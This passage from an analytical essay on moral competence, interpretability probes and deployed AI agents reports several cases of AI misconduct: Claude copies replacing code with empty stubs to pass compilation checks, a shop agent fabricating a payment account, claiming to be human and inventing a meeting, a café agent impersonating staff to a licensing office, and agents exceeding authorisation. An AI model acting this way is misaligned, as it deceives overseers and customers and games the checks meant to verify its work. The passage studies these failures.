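Few people would be morally competent if competence required them to report correctly what led them to each verdict. So a model's invented explanation doesn't by itself show that its verdict was unfounded. A person's intuition can respond to the right things even when the person can't describe them. A nurse may sense that a patient is being bullied by his family, give a confused account of how she knows, and still be right for good reasons. She would not have had the same intuition if the family had been kind, but she would have had it whatever they were wearing.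 Anyone who defends a model with this reply has to show that its verdicts depend on the facts in the same way.

### Coherence when models act

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested this on models acting as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only giving advice. In one scenario, the agent works in customer support and can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In another, it can stop a chemical leak but has been instructed to wait for legal review. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks what happens to her data, and the agent is supposed to send her a link instead of answering.

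Libert and colleagues didn't decide which choice was right. They set four conditions that they think any coherent way of choosing should satisfy:

- **Stability:** rewording the scenario should not change how often the agent acts.
- **Monotonicity:** as one relevant factor increases, such as the price of the plan, the agent's behaviour should move in one direction or stay the same.
- **Decisiveness:** the agent should not choose differently each time it meets an identical situation.
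- **Pareto viability:** if everyone involved prefers one option and those in charge permit it, the agent should choose it.

Monotonicity is the overall change in an agent's recommendation rate divided by the sum of the changes at each step. Suppose an agent recommends the plan in 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 30% of runs as the price rises through five levels. The overall change is 60 points and the steps add up to 30 + 30 + 20 + 20 = 100 points, so the score is 0.6 before a correction for chance. An agent whose rate only fell would score 1.

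Nine models each completed 10,500 runs, covering five wordings of every scenario at five levels of the relevant factor. None satisfied all four conditions in all three scenarios. For eight of the nine, rewording alone changed how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points in at least one situation. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Doing well in one scenario didn't predict doing well in another. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the question about data.

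However, the models did respond to morally relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan 96% of the time when it cost slightly more and 2% of the time when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9 on monotonicity. The stakes and the wording both affected the choices, much as the need for a car and the distance both affected answers to the car wash question.

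A high score doesn't establish moral competence either. Several models did very well on the chemical leak scenario by doing what the engineer asked, regardless of the size of the danger, unless the scenario settled the question against the request. Libert and colleagues accept this limitation, since they intend their conditions as a minimum. The demand for decisiveness is also debatable, because a thoughtful person who finds two options equally good might choose either.

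Holding firmly to a principle could also lower a score. In the scenario about data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently gave customers a direct answer. It sometimes did so even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said she would rather read the policy online. Openness was a good reason to answer her at first, but not once the answer might be wrong and she no longer wanted it.

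The study used only three scripted scenarios, so it can't show how common such failures are, and Libert and colleagues didn't run it on people. Lazar considers the objection that researchers hold models to a higher standard of coherence than people meet. He answers that people's lapses matter less because courts, employers and neighbours help to restrain people's behaviour, and that we needn't settle for machines that do only as well as people.

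Libert and colleagues offer two explanations of the instability. A model may have a stable way of judging that wording sometimes disrupts, or it may have none, so that its verdicts always depend on wording. Both explanations fit the observed behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look inside the models for states that represent a case's moral features and stay the same when the wording changes.

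## Evidence from inside the models

Two language models can give identical answers but compute them differently, as Block's lookup machine shows in an extreme form. Researchers can expose some of these differences by altering the questions, and if they have a model's weights, they can also examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

These numbers, called activations, form a long vector for each token at each layer of the network. Nobody assigned them a meaning, so researchers need a standard for deciding whether a pattern in them represents anything.

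### When a state represents something

Millière and Buckner describe two main conditions for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, and the system must use that information. They illustrate both with grammatical number, which determines the verb's form in a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing".

To look for the information, researchers run the model on many sentences whose subjects they have labelled as singular or plural, and record the activations just before the verb. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the label from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number h in the vector by a weight w, and adds up the results and a constant:

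score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

The probe answers "plural" if the score is positive and "singular" if it is negative. For example, if the vector had only two numbers, 4 and 1, and the probe had learned the weights 1 and −2, with b = 0, the score would be (4 × 1) + (1 × −2) + 0 = 2, so the probe would answer "plural". If the probe is right about new sentences, including ones where the nearest noun differs from the subject in grammatical number, the activations carry information about the subject.

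The model may still not use this information. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and let the model continue from there. Here, they could replace (4, 1) with (3.2, 2.6), which lowers the probe's score to −2. If the model uses the information, it should now write "is" instead of "are". The change must leave other information intact, because scrambling the whole vector would spoil the verb even if the model didn't use the information the probe found. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and others, who erased information about number from a model's activations and found that the model became worse at choosing verbs.

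Passing both tests does not show that the state can be mistaken. Suppose a model writes "The label on the boxes are torn", and the probe decodes "plural" from its activations. The state is wrong if it represents the grammatical number of the subject, but it may instead correctly represent the number of the most prominent noun. On Mollo and Millière's account, "plural" is a mistake if training preserved the state because it helped to match verbs with subjects. Researchers can check whether this mistake caused the wrong verb by changing the state to "singular" and seeing whether the model writes "is".

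### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known study of this kind used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, whether a move is legal depends on discs across the board, not just on the previous move.

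Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F4 or D6, and the model had to predict the next one. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% afterwards. Memorising games can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

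They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the network's best layer, compared with 26% at the same layer of an untrained network. This difference suggests that training had added something and that the more powerful probes weren't just computing the board from traces of the moves, since an untrained network's activations contain those traces too.

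*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network records each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. This makes sense because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players. With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate.

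A high probe score can mean little if a simpler method would score almost as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a baseline that labelled each disc by the player who placed it and ignored later colour changes. It got 81% of the "mine" and "yours" labels right, against 99% for the probe, so the network must also track colour changes. The older linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below its own baseline of 80%, so it gave no evidence of such tracking.

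Li and colleagues also tested whether Othello-GPT used its record of the board. They took an unfinished game, chose one square, such as E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe read the disc there as black instead of white. The network's predictions changed to the moves legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves stayed the same. A network that relied only on the list should have made the same predictions as before. In 1,000 such tests, the new predictions contained 0.12 mistakes on average, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The original predictions would have averaged 2.68 mistakes on the altered boards.

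Another 1,000 tests used positions that no legal game can reach, and averaged 0.06 mistakes, compared with 2.59. These positions cannot have appeared in the network's training data, so this is strong evidence that it computes legal moves from its record of the board. The result doesn't seem limited to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

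### Many local rules

Othello-GPT seems to update the board in a messier way than a programmer would. A programmer would probably write one short procedure that checks every line from the new disc and flips the trapped discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron (a single unit of the network) that Lin and others had found a year earlier. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule works only for those squares. It also doesn't depend on whose discs were on B4 and C4, which matters in the real game, so other parts of the network have to correct it when it is wrong.

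Researchers call such a collection of local rules a "bag of heuristics". Singh and colleagues tried to describe all 2,048 neurons in one layer with short rules, and succeeded fairly well for 913 of them. They then took individual squares and switched off the neurons that detect one pattern of discs that makes a move there legal. This harmed the network's predictions about five to ten times as much when that pattern was present as when a different pattern made the move legal. But the network usually still gave the move some probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. They also mention 2025 work that found circuits, not made up of such rules, for changing the colour of discs. The bag of heuristics therefore describes part of the network well but may not describe all of it.

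A network's coherence also depends on the games it is trained on. van Duijn and colleagues report that a network trained on random games passed tests for a single consistent model of the board, while a network trained on championship games failed them. They conclude that a network recovers the structure of its world only as far as predicting its training data requires. Experts avoid most of the positions that random play produces, so a network can predict their moves without learning what happens in those positions. Li and colleagues' championship collection was also more than a hundred times smaller than their random one, which may explain part of the difference.

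Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether networks can apply what they have learned to new tasks. They took a network that had learned Othello and trained it further to reproduce the board. It often got squares wrong, yet the board it produced frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had apparently kept little more information about the board than it needed to predict legal moves.

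This can be consistent with the successful probes. If a probe gets 99% of squares right and its mistakes are independent, it will get all 64 squares right on only about half of the boards (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53).

Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted their positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to

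m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The formula that best matched the network's answers was different for each sample of solar systems. For one sample it was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. In terms of Mitchell and Krakauer's comparison, the network had got as far as Kepler but not Newton. It had never needed to compute a force to predict positions, so its failure is not very surprising, but someone who understood why the planets move as they do could have worked out the force.

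These findings make "understanding" a risky word unless the writer says what the network understands. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that the Othello experiments supported the view that language models build world models, and he linked this to a qualified claim that they understand the world. According to *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), the interventions establish that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. If "understanding" means only that, Ng's claim is correct for Othello, but calling the representation a world model does not justify a stronger claim.

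Othello-GPT understands positions well enough to tell which moves are legal. Millière and Buckner find no evidence that it uses its record of the board to play out future moves, as a person planning a game would. People often rely on rules of thumb too, but someone who knows how to play Othello could also immediately play on a board with ten rows.

### Colours, places and dates

The moves of an Othello game completely determine the position, but ordinary text leaves out most of the world it describes, so we also need evidence from models trained on ordinary text.

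According to Li and colleagues, a 2021 study by Abdou and others found that the arrangement of colour words in BERT's activations corresponded to a standard three-dimensional colour space. In such an arrangement, "red" would be closer to "orange" than to "blue", as the colours themselves are. Patel and Pavlick's study covered colour and direction terms, but its evidence comes from the models' answers to prompts, not directly from their activations.

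Places allow a more precise test because they have coordinates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark reported that probes could read the locations of named places from the activations of Llama 2. They reported similar results for dates. But a name can reveal a location, because a reader who has never heard of a town can often guess its country from the spelling.

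Garg measured how well a place's location can be predicted from the spelling of its name alone, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Short combinations of letters gave an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The probes explained 63% to 77% of the variation that spelling did not, so Llama 2's activations contain geographical information beyond the letters of the name.

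For places within New York City, however, predicting location from spelling gave an R² of 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 for the smallest version of the model and 0.36 for the largest. Many of these names include a borough or a street number. The scores are evidence that the model represents roughly where places are in the world, but not that it represents detailed locations within New York.

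Garg didn't test whether the model uses this information. A model could contain readable coordinates and still answer a question about travel by relying on familiar phrases. Millière and Buckner consider it controversial whether ordinary language models use such correspondences with the real world, as Othello-GPT does with its board.

### Procedures that work for any content

Some internal evidence concerns how a model reasons rather than what it knows. In the program "a = 7, b = a, c = b", finding the value of c requires following the chain from c to b to a. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 study in which Y. Wu and others trained a network on programs of this kind. The network relied on shallow shortcuts at first, but later developed a general mechanism that passed information along the chain, whatever the variables and values. Interventions showed that the network used this mechanism.

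The study shows that learning from statistics can produce more than associations between particular items. But the network learned from artificial programs, so we cannot assume that a chatbot follows the same procedure when someone asks who owes money to whom.

Related evidence comes from ordinary language models. To answer a question about "Ana has the key and Ben has the map", a model must keep track of who has what. Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that on specific tasks of this kind, language models attach something like an abstract label to each person and a matching label to the thing that person has. The labels do not depend on what the things are.

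G. Kim and others found in 2025 that language models can also form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the logical conclusion is hard to believe. This may explain how models come to make human-like mistakes about believable conclusions. It also resembles the car wash question, where models had the relevant knowledge but something else determined their answers. In such cases, finding the right procedure inside a model does not guarantee that the procedure will determine what the model writes.

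### Probes for truth

A probe that detected whether a model represents a statement as true would be useful on any subject. Millière and Buckner report that in 2024 Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular probes of this kind. Probes trained on a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

Suppose, for example, that a probe has learned to detect whether a sentence pairs a city with the right country. It correctly accepts "Paris is in France" and rejects "Paris is in Spain". But it also accepts "Paris is not in France" and rejects "Paris is not in Spain". It gets both negations wrong, which is worse than guessing, since a guesser would get about half of them right. The probe is detecting something that usually accompanies truth in simple positive sentences.

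The failure doesn't affect every truth probe. Garg also checked results by Marks and Tegmark, who had trained probes on statements about cities together with their negations. Tested on negated statements about the English translations of Spanish words, these probes were 96% to 99% accurate. A baseline that used only the wording was at chance. When the training statements compared numbers instead, the probes scored 0.97 on translations and the baseline scored 0.49. The probes had therefore recovered

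(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94

of what the baseline had missed. On the number comparisons themselves, the wording alone gave 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score there would show very little.

These results suggest that language models carry some information about truth that applies across topics and to negated statements. But all the statements were simple ones that most people who know the facts would agree on, so an internal state that tracked what most writers affirm would do equally well. The two would differ on popular myths, such as the claim that Napoleon was unusually short. A probe for truth should classify the myth as false even if the training text often repeats it.

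Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. It should be accurate and logically coherent, the same method should detect it across subjects, and the model should use it to decide what to write. They argued in 2024 that existing methods did not meet this standard. Garg's figures support accuracy and some uniformity across subjects, but they don't test whether the model uses the state to decide what to write.

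### Norms inside a model

In 2022 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported what they called a moral direction in BERT. They compared the model's vectors for short questions about whether to do something, such as smile at someone or kill someone. The vectors varied most along a direction that roughly separated acts people recommend from acts they condemn, and an act's position along it broadly agreed with people's ratings. They also used the direction to filter the output of another model, GPT-2, which made its text less toxic.

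This is evidence that BERT's activations carry information about approval. But a list of pleasant and nasty words might also do well on such short questions, so the result should be compared with a baseline like Garg's. A good probe would also have to distinguish killing time from killing a neighbour. The experiment with GPT-2 shows that researchers can use the direction, but it doesn't show that BERT used it. BERT learned mainly by filling in missing words, so on Mollo and Millière's account the direction's function would be to track what people call wrong, even when they are mistaken.

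Probes for social concepts face the same difficulty. In 2024 Chen and others reported that they could read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of a Llama 2 chatbot. This information matters for manners because people speak differently to a child than to a judge. Garg found that a classifier given only the words of the conversations was 92% to 98% accurate, while the probes were 94% to 98% accurate. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so almost any method could detect them. Garg concludes that the scores do not settle whether the model represents its users.

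The scenarios from Libert and colleagues suggest a better test for norms. How often their agents recommended an expensive plan to a confused elderly customer depended on the wording. Researchers could train a probe on some wordings and settings to detect whether the agent represents the plan as harmful to the customer, then test it on others, including negations such as "she would not miss the money". If the probe's output stayed the same while the agent's choice changed, the agent would have a stable grasp of the harm, but some wordings would keep the agent from acting on it. If the output changed too, the grasp itself would be unstable. To test whether the agent uses this representation, researchers could change it from "harmful" to "harmless" and see whether the agent became more willing to sell the plan.

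A positive result would still not show that the agent cared about the customer. A swindler also needs to know what she can afford.

### What is left of the objection

Othello-GPT and the network that learned to follow variables both learned only from sequences, yet interventions showed that they used something more than surface patterns. These results refute the crudest version of the brute force objection, the general claim that a system trained to predict text can contain nothing except associations between words. However, both studies involved small artificial worlds. For models trained on ordinary text, the evidence that they use what they represent internally is good for grammar but much weaker for maps, truth and moral concepts.

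The internal evidence supports a milder objection, that models learn piecemeal and apply what they learn only within limits. Othello-GPT's rules for particular squares and the changing laws of gravity fit this objection. A mechanism that works for any variable fits it less well, so its defenders need to say which abilities they mean.

People who think no such system could understand anything can accept all these results. Searle could say that he might do Othello-GPT's calculations by hand and learn nothing about Othello. Mollo and Millière could answer that the network's record of the board has the function of tracking discs, whether or not he knows it.

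Rhee takes an intermediate position. He counts internal findings, including directions related to emotions, as indirect evidence that models have a kind of reference derived from human language, but not as evidence that they refer or understand as people do. All three could agree on every probe score and intervention result and still disagree about what else understanding requires.

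## Common sense and norms in deployed systems

Deployed systems show whether a language model applies common sense when no question prompts it to. A benchmark question usually supplies the facts that matter, and the test ends once the model has answered. A model that runs a shop has to work out which facts matter, including some too obvious for anyone to mention, such as that people won't pay for a drink they can take free from the next fridge. It has to do this week after week, and money it wastes one week is gone the next.

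Deployments are much worse at showing why a model fails. Nobody runs the same shop twice with only one thing changed, and there is rarely a human shopkeeper with the same stock and customers for comparison. The public also hears mostly about striking cases. When the AI manager of a San Francisco store dismissed an employee in August 2026, Barmann (2026) reported it in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, while admitting that the coverage served Andon Labs, the start-up behind the store. Few people write articles about sensible decisions, such as routine orders for candles, so news coverage can't be used to estimate how often the mistakes happen.

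### A small shop in an office

Andon Labs also took part in the best-documented case. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The model was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

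The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the office chat system. It could search the web, and it could keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long to process at once. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and played the wholesalers without telling the model.

The shopkeeper, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, did some of this well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk and refused orders for sensitive items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that sells for $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told people to pay into an account it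 had made up.

Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although by one employee's estimate they made up 99% of its customers. An item that cost the shop $2 and was listed at $2.50, for example, would sell for about $1.88. When the employee questioned the discount, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

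The shop lost money, most steeply on cubes of tungsten and other metals, which became a craze after an employee jokingly asked for one. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes would cost, bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid.

On 31 March and 1 April, Claudius also claimed to be a person. It said that it had signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded a meeting with security that never took place, in which it supposedly learned that it was all an April Fool's joke. After that, it went back to normal business. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

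Anthropic attributes many of the business mistakes to poor tools, and suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. If so, Claudius may have understood discounts better than its prices suggest. The customers were also unusual, since many were deliberately trying to make it misbehave. But neither the training nor the customers explain the Irn-Bru case, where the same action would have pleased the customer and made a profit.

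### Better tools and a second phase

Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Claudius now had software for tracking customers, an inventory that always listed what each item had cost, and a browser for comparing suppliers. It could also collect payment before placing an order. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

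The shop's money-losing weeks became rare, and it opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. A critic could object that the company's staff supplied the missing common sense by writing the procedure, though human employees follow checklists too. The procedure told Claudius only to look up the prices, and Claudius still had to find and use them.

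Adding a second AI agent as Claudius's chief executive was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved roughly eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000, then miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. They ran on the same model, so the chief executive had many of the same blind spots as Claudius.

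We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the tools and instructions changed at the same time and the employees had begun to tire of haggling. Testing the old model with the new tools, and the new models with the old tools, would have helped separate these effects.

In 2026 Andon Labs put agents in charge of larger businesses, with mixed results. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that Andon Market, the San Francisco store managed by an agent called Luna, lost $13,000 in its first weeks. A store that has just paid painters and builders would normally be losing money, so the loss is weak evidence of how well Luna manages. Luna's mistakes are better evidence. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and it forgot to schedule any staff, which closed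 the store for three days.

Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, whose manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. AP (2026) reported that the café had taken more than $5,700 since mid-April but appeared to be struggling to make a profit. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start their own businesses. One of the listed ventures sells funeral programmes and has made two sales and lost $503, though many human founders do no better at first.

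### Knowing a norm, noticing it and acting on it

During the second phase of the office shop, an engineer asked Claudius to consider a contract for a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. The manager then cancelled the plan.

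The agents may have broken this norm because they did not know the law, because they knew it but did not notice that it applied to this contract, or because they noticed and went ahead anyway. They cancelled the contract promptly, which counts against the last explanation. To decide between the other two, one could ask the same model in a separate conversation what the Onion Futures Act prohibits. Most shopkeepers have never heard of the Act, so even if the agents did not know it, that would be little evidence about their common sense.

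Claudius's response to shoplifting is more revealing. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius asked that person to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius probably failed to recognize that a conversation about stolen snacks had become a job offer. Ignorance of minimum wages is an unlikely explanation, because people write about them so much.

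An agent can also forget a norm. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the worker dismissed by Luna, the AI manager, had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. A model that runs for months can process only part of its history at a time, and a rule outside that part may no longer affect its decisions. This is a fault of memory, which a person with a good sense of fairness may also have.

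According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona also posed as Andon Labs employees in emails to the department that licenses alcohol sales. A current chatbot would almost certainly say, if asked, that impersonating a colleague is dishonest. Mona may have failed to notice that the emails were dishonest, or it may have noted this in its reasoning and failed to act on it.

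To test for each failure, researchers can ask the model about the norm directly, then give it a task where the norm applies but the prompt doesn't mention it. They can check whether the model raises the norm and whether this changes its choice. Models that recommended walking to the car wash mostly knew that the car had to be there but failed to apply this. A model whose choices don't match its stated reasons may have noticed the right considerations without acting on them.

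Developers also reported in 2026 that some of their agents had exceeded what they were authorised to do. Such a case doesn't by itself show a failure of understanding. The agent may have mistaken a real system for part of a test, or nobody may have told it where the limits were. It may also have recognised the limit and pursued its task regardless, in which case the problem lies in its goals.

### Physical knowledge in robots

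Mona's mistakes at the café were about kitchens as well as norms. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until they told it that the eggs would probably explode. Mona only had to write about eggs, whereas a model controlling a robot has to apply what it knows about objects while they move.

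In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave 12 general-purpose models control of several robots, mostly in simulation. In some tests, the model had to set the forces in a robot's motors itself. In others, it supervised a controller, a separate neural network that researchers had already trained to move the robot.

Models mostly failed when they had to produce the movements themselves. None ever got a humanoid robot with 29 joints to stand up from the floor. They had an easier job with a robot arm, choosing each small movement of the gripper from camera images and force readings to do simple kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Claude Mythos Preview did best, completing 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%), and several models completed none.

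Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the model was computing, so slow responses don't explain the humanoid's failure. But the failure is still weak evidence that the model lacks common sense. People who know how to stand up couldn't do it by typing in the forces for 29 motors, because they can't express that skill in numbers.

Every language model succeeded much more often when supervising a controller than it had alone. The controller proposed each movement of the arm, and the model could accept, change or replace it. On familiar tasks, though, the controller did even better without supervision. Mythos Preview, for example, often overrode proposals that would have worked.

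Berman and colleagues then added three tasks that the controller could not do. Older Claude models accepted its proposals about as often as before, while Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 accepted far fewer. These newer models could apparently tell whether the advice was good. They sometimes completed the new tasks too, although only Mythos Preview did so in a substantial share of its attempts. These results are rough because each model made only 36 attempts.

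Much of the remaining difficulty was in judging where things were. Telling a model which way a walking robot was facing improved results in every configuration tested. A pointer that identified the object at a chosen spot and gave its distance raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten robot-arm tasks from 6% to 32%.

Trials with a real robot dog produced similar mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a trash can ahead but judged it safe to continue because the can appeared to the left of a mark at the centre of the image. The can was directly in front of the dog, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table it was looking for reflected in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the door until the researchers stopped it. Opus 4.6 plainly had the knowledge that a robot should avoid trash cans, but it misjudged whether the can was to the left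 or straight ahead. Spatial relations were also the hardest part of the EWoK benchmark for earlier models.

The same models can be very good at writing programs for robots. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 completed four programming tasks for a robot dog, such as connecting to its camera, in under ten minutes. Two teams of Anthropic employees without robotics expertise had taken three and six hours, the faster one with help from an older Claude model. Yet Opus 4.7 could not write a program that controlled a beach ball well enough to bring it back. The employees' programs had also failed at this, but after some practice the employees could nudge the ball back by steering the dog with a hand-held controller.

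### Half a million lines of code

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which detects many memory errors before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

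Before Sumner adopted the new version, it passed Bun's entire test suite of more than a million checks, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is not a neutral source. But Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the version number of a Bun build that had not yet been fully released. This supports Sumner's claim that the translated version was already in everyday use.

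Sumner supervised the models in this work. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then monitored the work for most of the 11 days. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. When an error recurred, he changed the instructions and had the models redo the work.

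One such problem resembled a failure to act on a norm. When the copies were told to get every part of the program to compile, which means passing Rust's automatic checks, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. This followed the wording of the instruction but defeated its purpose. These copies also wrote suspiciously long comments justifying their workarounds, which suggests they had registered that the workarounds needed an excuse. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to defend, and the problem disappeared within hours.

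The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, one kind of check always runs the code inside it. The similar-looking Rust version leaves that code out of the finished program, so a necessary step ran in testing but not for users. A translator that relied on surface resemblance would make this kind of mistake, but so might a tired programmer. Resemblance alone could hardly have produced half a million lines of code that passed a million checks.

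Translating Bun was a far larger job than selling snacks, so the length of a task can't fully explain why these systems fail. The old code already specified what the new program should do, and the compiler and tests quickly exposed many wrong attempts. Claudius had no comparable check to show that $100 was a good price for Irn-Bru. But Sumner was also using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a much newer model than any that ran the office shop, so we can't tell from these two cases how much the checks helped and how much the better model did.
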